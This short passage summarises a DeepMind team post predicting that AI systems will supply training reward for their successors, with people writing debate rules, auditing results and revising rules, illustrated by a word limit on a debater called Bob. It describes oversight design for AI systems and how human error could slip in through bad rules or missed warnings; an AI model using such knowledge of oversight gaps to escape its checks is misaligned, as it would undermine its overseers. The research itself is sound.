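The DeepMind team's post predicts that current AI systems will supply the reward for training the next generation, partly because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, far more than a person could read in time. People would instead write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules when something went wrong. Human error would then cause harm through a badly chosen rule or a missed warning sign instead of a mistaken verdict. The word limit on Bob is an example of a debate rule, and the team could tell that it worked because they had the answers to the problems.
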